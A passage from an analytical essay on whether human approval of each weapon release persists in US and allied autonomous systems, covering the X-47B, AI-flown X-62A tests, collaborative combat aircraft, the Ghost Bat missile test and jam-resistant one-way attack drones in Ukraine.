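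Meanwhile Hegseth was building an organisation around the technology, the Autonomous Warfare Command. Peniston (2026) reported on 30 September, in *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*, that it would be the military's twelfth combatant command, with the same rank as the headquarters that run American operations in the Middle East and the Pacific. By 2 December an internal memo had set near-term deadlines for the plan (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). We can infer little from the name about who will approve attacks, since a command with that title could operate thousands of drones that each need a person's permission to fire. People still did not agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant, as Tan (2026) complained that July in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

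The first half of Sparrow's prediction has therefore come true, though not in the way he described. The colonel's assurance never became a general rule, so American policy had no requirement for individual approval to abandon under pressure. The Pentagon could revise the 2023 directive without removing such a requirement.

### Jets without a target

In January 2012 the Los Angeles Times reported on the X-47B, a Navy jet that a computer would fly to and from an aircraft carrier without a pilot steering it from the ground. The newspaper asked who would be accountable, and Sharkey listed the candidates: the commander, the politician who authorised the mission, the people who bought the aircraft, and the manufacturer.

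The X-47B landed on a carrier in July 2013 and refuelled in the air in 2015. It had weapons bays but never released a weapon in its tests, so nobody had to choose a target or authorise a shot. The Navy then dropped its plan for an attack and surveillance successor in favour of a tanker, the MQ-25. The fear of 2012 was a reasonable one to raise about a future bomber, but the Navy never demonstrated that the X-47B could decide whom to bomb, which is a separate ability from landing on a moving ship.

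In 2014 the US Air Force replaced the Flight Plan with *RPA Vector*, which covers the years 2013 to 2038. RPA stands for "remotely piloted aircraft", the term the service had come to prefer because it emphasises the pilot. The planners were still interested in swarms, loyal wingmen and more automation, and the new title did not guarantee that a person would stay in the loop. By then the Pentagon's directive determined what the Air Force needed permission to build.

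Tests of an F-16 flown by artificial intelligence came closer to combat. Between December 2022 and September 2023, the Air Force and DARPA made 21 flights with the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that software can control it. In the last of these tests it manoeuvred against an F-16 with a human pilot, and the two came within 2,000 feet of each other. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could take over. The testers had chosen the opponent, and nobody had to authorise live fire because there was none.

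Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall flew in the X-62A in May 2024. Afterwards he told the Associated Press that he would trust the software to decide whether to launch weapons, but also that people would always oversee the use of weapons. These statements are compatible if oversight means a person on the loop, but not if it means a person must approve each shot, as the Army colonel described it in 2002. The tests only partly support Kendall's confidence, because a dogfight against one known aircraft in an empty sky measures flying skill and reaction time but not the ability to tell an enemy from an airliner.

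### Collaborative combat aircraft

The Air Force's successor to the loyal wingman is the *collaborative combat aircraft*, an unmanned jet that flies with crewed fighters and carries sensors, jammers or missiles. Two designs, General Atomics' YFQ-42A and Anduril's YFQ-44A, first flew in 2025. They are meant to fly much of a mission by themselves while a pilot gives them tasks.

The best public account of who does what in such an attack comes from an Australian test in December 2025, in which a Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat destroyed a target drone with an air-to-air missile. According to Boeing, a crewed F/A-18F fighter found and tracked the target and shared the data. The Ghost Bat moved into position, and the crew of an E-7A radar aircraft then authorised it to fire. People had chosen the target before the test and a person approved the shot, so the Ghost Bat operated with a person in the loop.

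A collaborative combat aircraft also fired a missile in July 2026. A launch alone is weak evidence about approval, because someone watching from the ground could not tell three arrangements apart. A pilot in a nearby fighter might have selected the target and given permission, an operator on the ground might have done so, or the software might have fired once the target entered an area where commanders had allowed it to attack. On a test range, planners pick the target drone beforehand in all three cases. The cases differ in which commands the aircraft received and when, which is the kind of record that Gubrud and Altmann wanted inspectors to check.

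That October an F-22 pilot directed a collaborative combat aircraft in flight, an arrangement that could preserve human approval when satellite links fail. But directing an aircraft, such as sending it ahead to search an area, is different from authorising a shot, and a pilot who is evading missiles may have little attention left for several wingmen. The rules of engagement that would determine whether human approval is required in a war are not public, as is normal.

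StormShroud, Britain's first aircraft of this type, raises the question of killing less directly. This small drone, which the Royal Air Force introduced in 2025, jams enemy radars to protect crewed fighters. It carries no missiles, so there is no launch for a person to approve, although a Typhoon pilot may fire at a radar that it has helped to expose. If American rules applied, much of what it does might fit the exemption for non-lethal force against objects.

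None of these flights shows a large unmanned jet releasing a live weapon on a target that software had chosen without a person's approval. By December 2026, no public evidence had refuted the assurance for this class of aircraft, but the assurance had hardly been tested. The Ghost Bat could request approval because its communication links worked, and the requirement would be harder to keep in a war where those links failed.

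### Drones that do not come back

A *one-way attack drone* carries an explosive charge and destroys itself when it hits its target. The smallest, which soldiers steer with a camera and goggles, cost a few hundred dollars each in Ukraine. Kendall expected a collaborative combat aircraft to cost perhaps $25 million to $30 million. At $500 a drone, $25 million would buy 50,000 of them. The Pentagon also wanted large numbers of cheap weapons, and Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, already linked its programme for them to the question of human approval.

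One-way drones differ greatly in which tasks their software handles. The Iranian-designed Shahed that Russia fires at Ukrainian cities usually flies to coordinates that someone entered before launch. Like a Tomahawk missile, it can kill civilians indiscriminately without being an autonomous weapon, because a person chose where it would strike.

Smaller drones increasingly use *terminal guidance*. An operator marks a vehicle in the drone's camera view, and software then tracks the image and steers the drone into the vehicle, even if jamming cuts the link near the end of the flight. In a 2025 CSIS report, Kateryna Bondar estimated that 10% to 20% of drones hit their targets without such automation and 70% to 80% with it. The estimate comes from the war, not a controlled trial, so better crews or easier targets may account for some of the difference.

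A person still chooses the target of such a drone. Under the American scheme, it would normally count as semi-autonomous and need no senior review, and the lost-link rule of 2012 would let it finish the attack. But the operator loses the chance to reverse the decision. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour takes 36 seconds to cover the last kilometre. If a wounded soldier crawls out of the vehicle and surrenders during that time, or a civilian stops to help, an operator without a link cannot call off the attack. Artillery crews cannot call back a shell either, but people had hoped that a weapon with a camera would give its operator more control.

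Some drones may go further and find their own targets, as Harpy has long done with radars. A United Nations panel on Libya reported in 2021 that the Turkish-made Kargu-2, used there the year before, was programmed to attack without a data connection to its operator. The panel did not establish that any Kargu-2 had selected its own target or killed anyone. In 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence described a Russian drone, the V2U, as able to search for and select targets by itself. Ukrainian specialists had examined captured drones, which gives the claim some support, but recovered computer parts are better evidence of what a drone could do than of what it did in flight.

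The 2009 arguments fit small one-way drones better than large jets. A jet that loses its link can fly home, and an air force has a strong reason to want it back. A one-way drone with 20 minutes of battery will be lost whatever happens, so its makers have good reason to let it complete the attack without a link. Jamming is also heaviest close to the ground near the front, where these drones fly. Competition between Russia and Ukraine has spread new designs within months, as Sparrow expected would happen once one side had an advantage. Speed has mattered less than he thought, except for drones that intercept other drones, and those targets have nobody aboard.

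Soldiers at war automated the last seconds of an attack with cheap parts while expensive jets were still making practice flights with a pilot alongside. This was roughly the reverse of the order the Flight Plan predicted, in which decades of work on advanced aircraft would lead to automatic target engagement between 2025 and 2047.

But jamming has not ended human approval as simply as Sparrow predicted. With terminal guidance, the drone needs no link at the end of its flight, and the operator still chooses the target, provided that the target is visible before the picture disappears. If jamming starts ten kilometres from a target that the operator can recognise on camera only from one kilometre away, the picture disappears too early and terminal guidance doesn't help. One solution is to let the software search for the target. Another, which both armies have used widely since 2024, is a drone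 that unrolls a thin optical fibre behind it. Jammers cannot cut that connection, so the operator can see the target and decide until impact.

A 20-kilometre optical fibre is long enough for much of the fighting in eastern Ukraine, but not for a jet that has to fly 1,000 nautical miles from a carrier to the Chinese coast.
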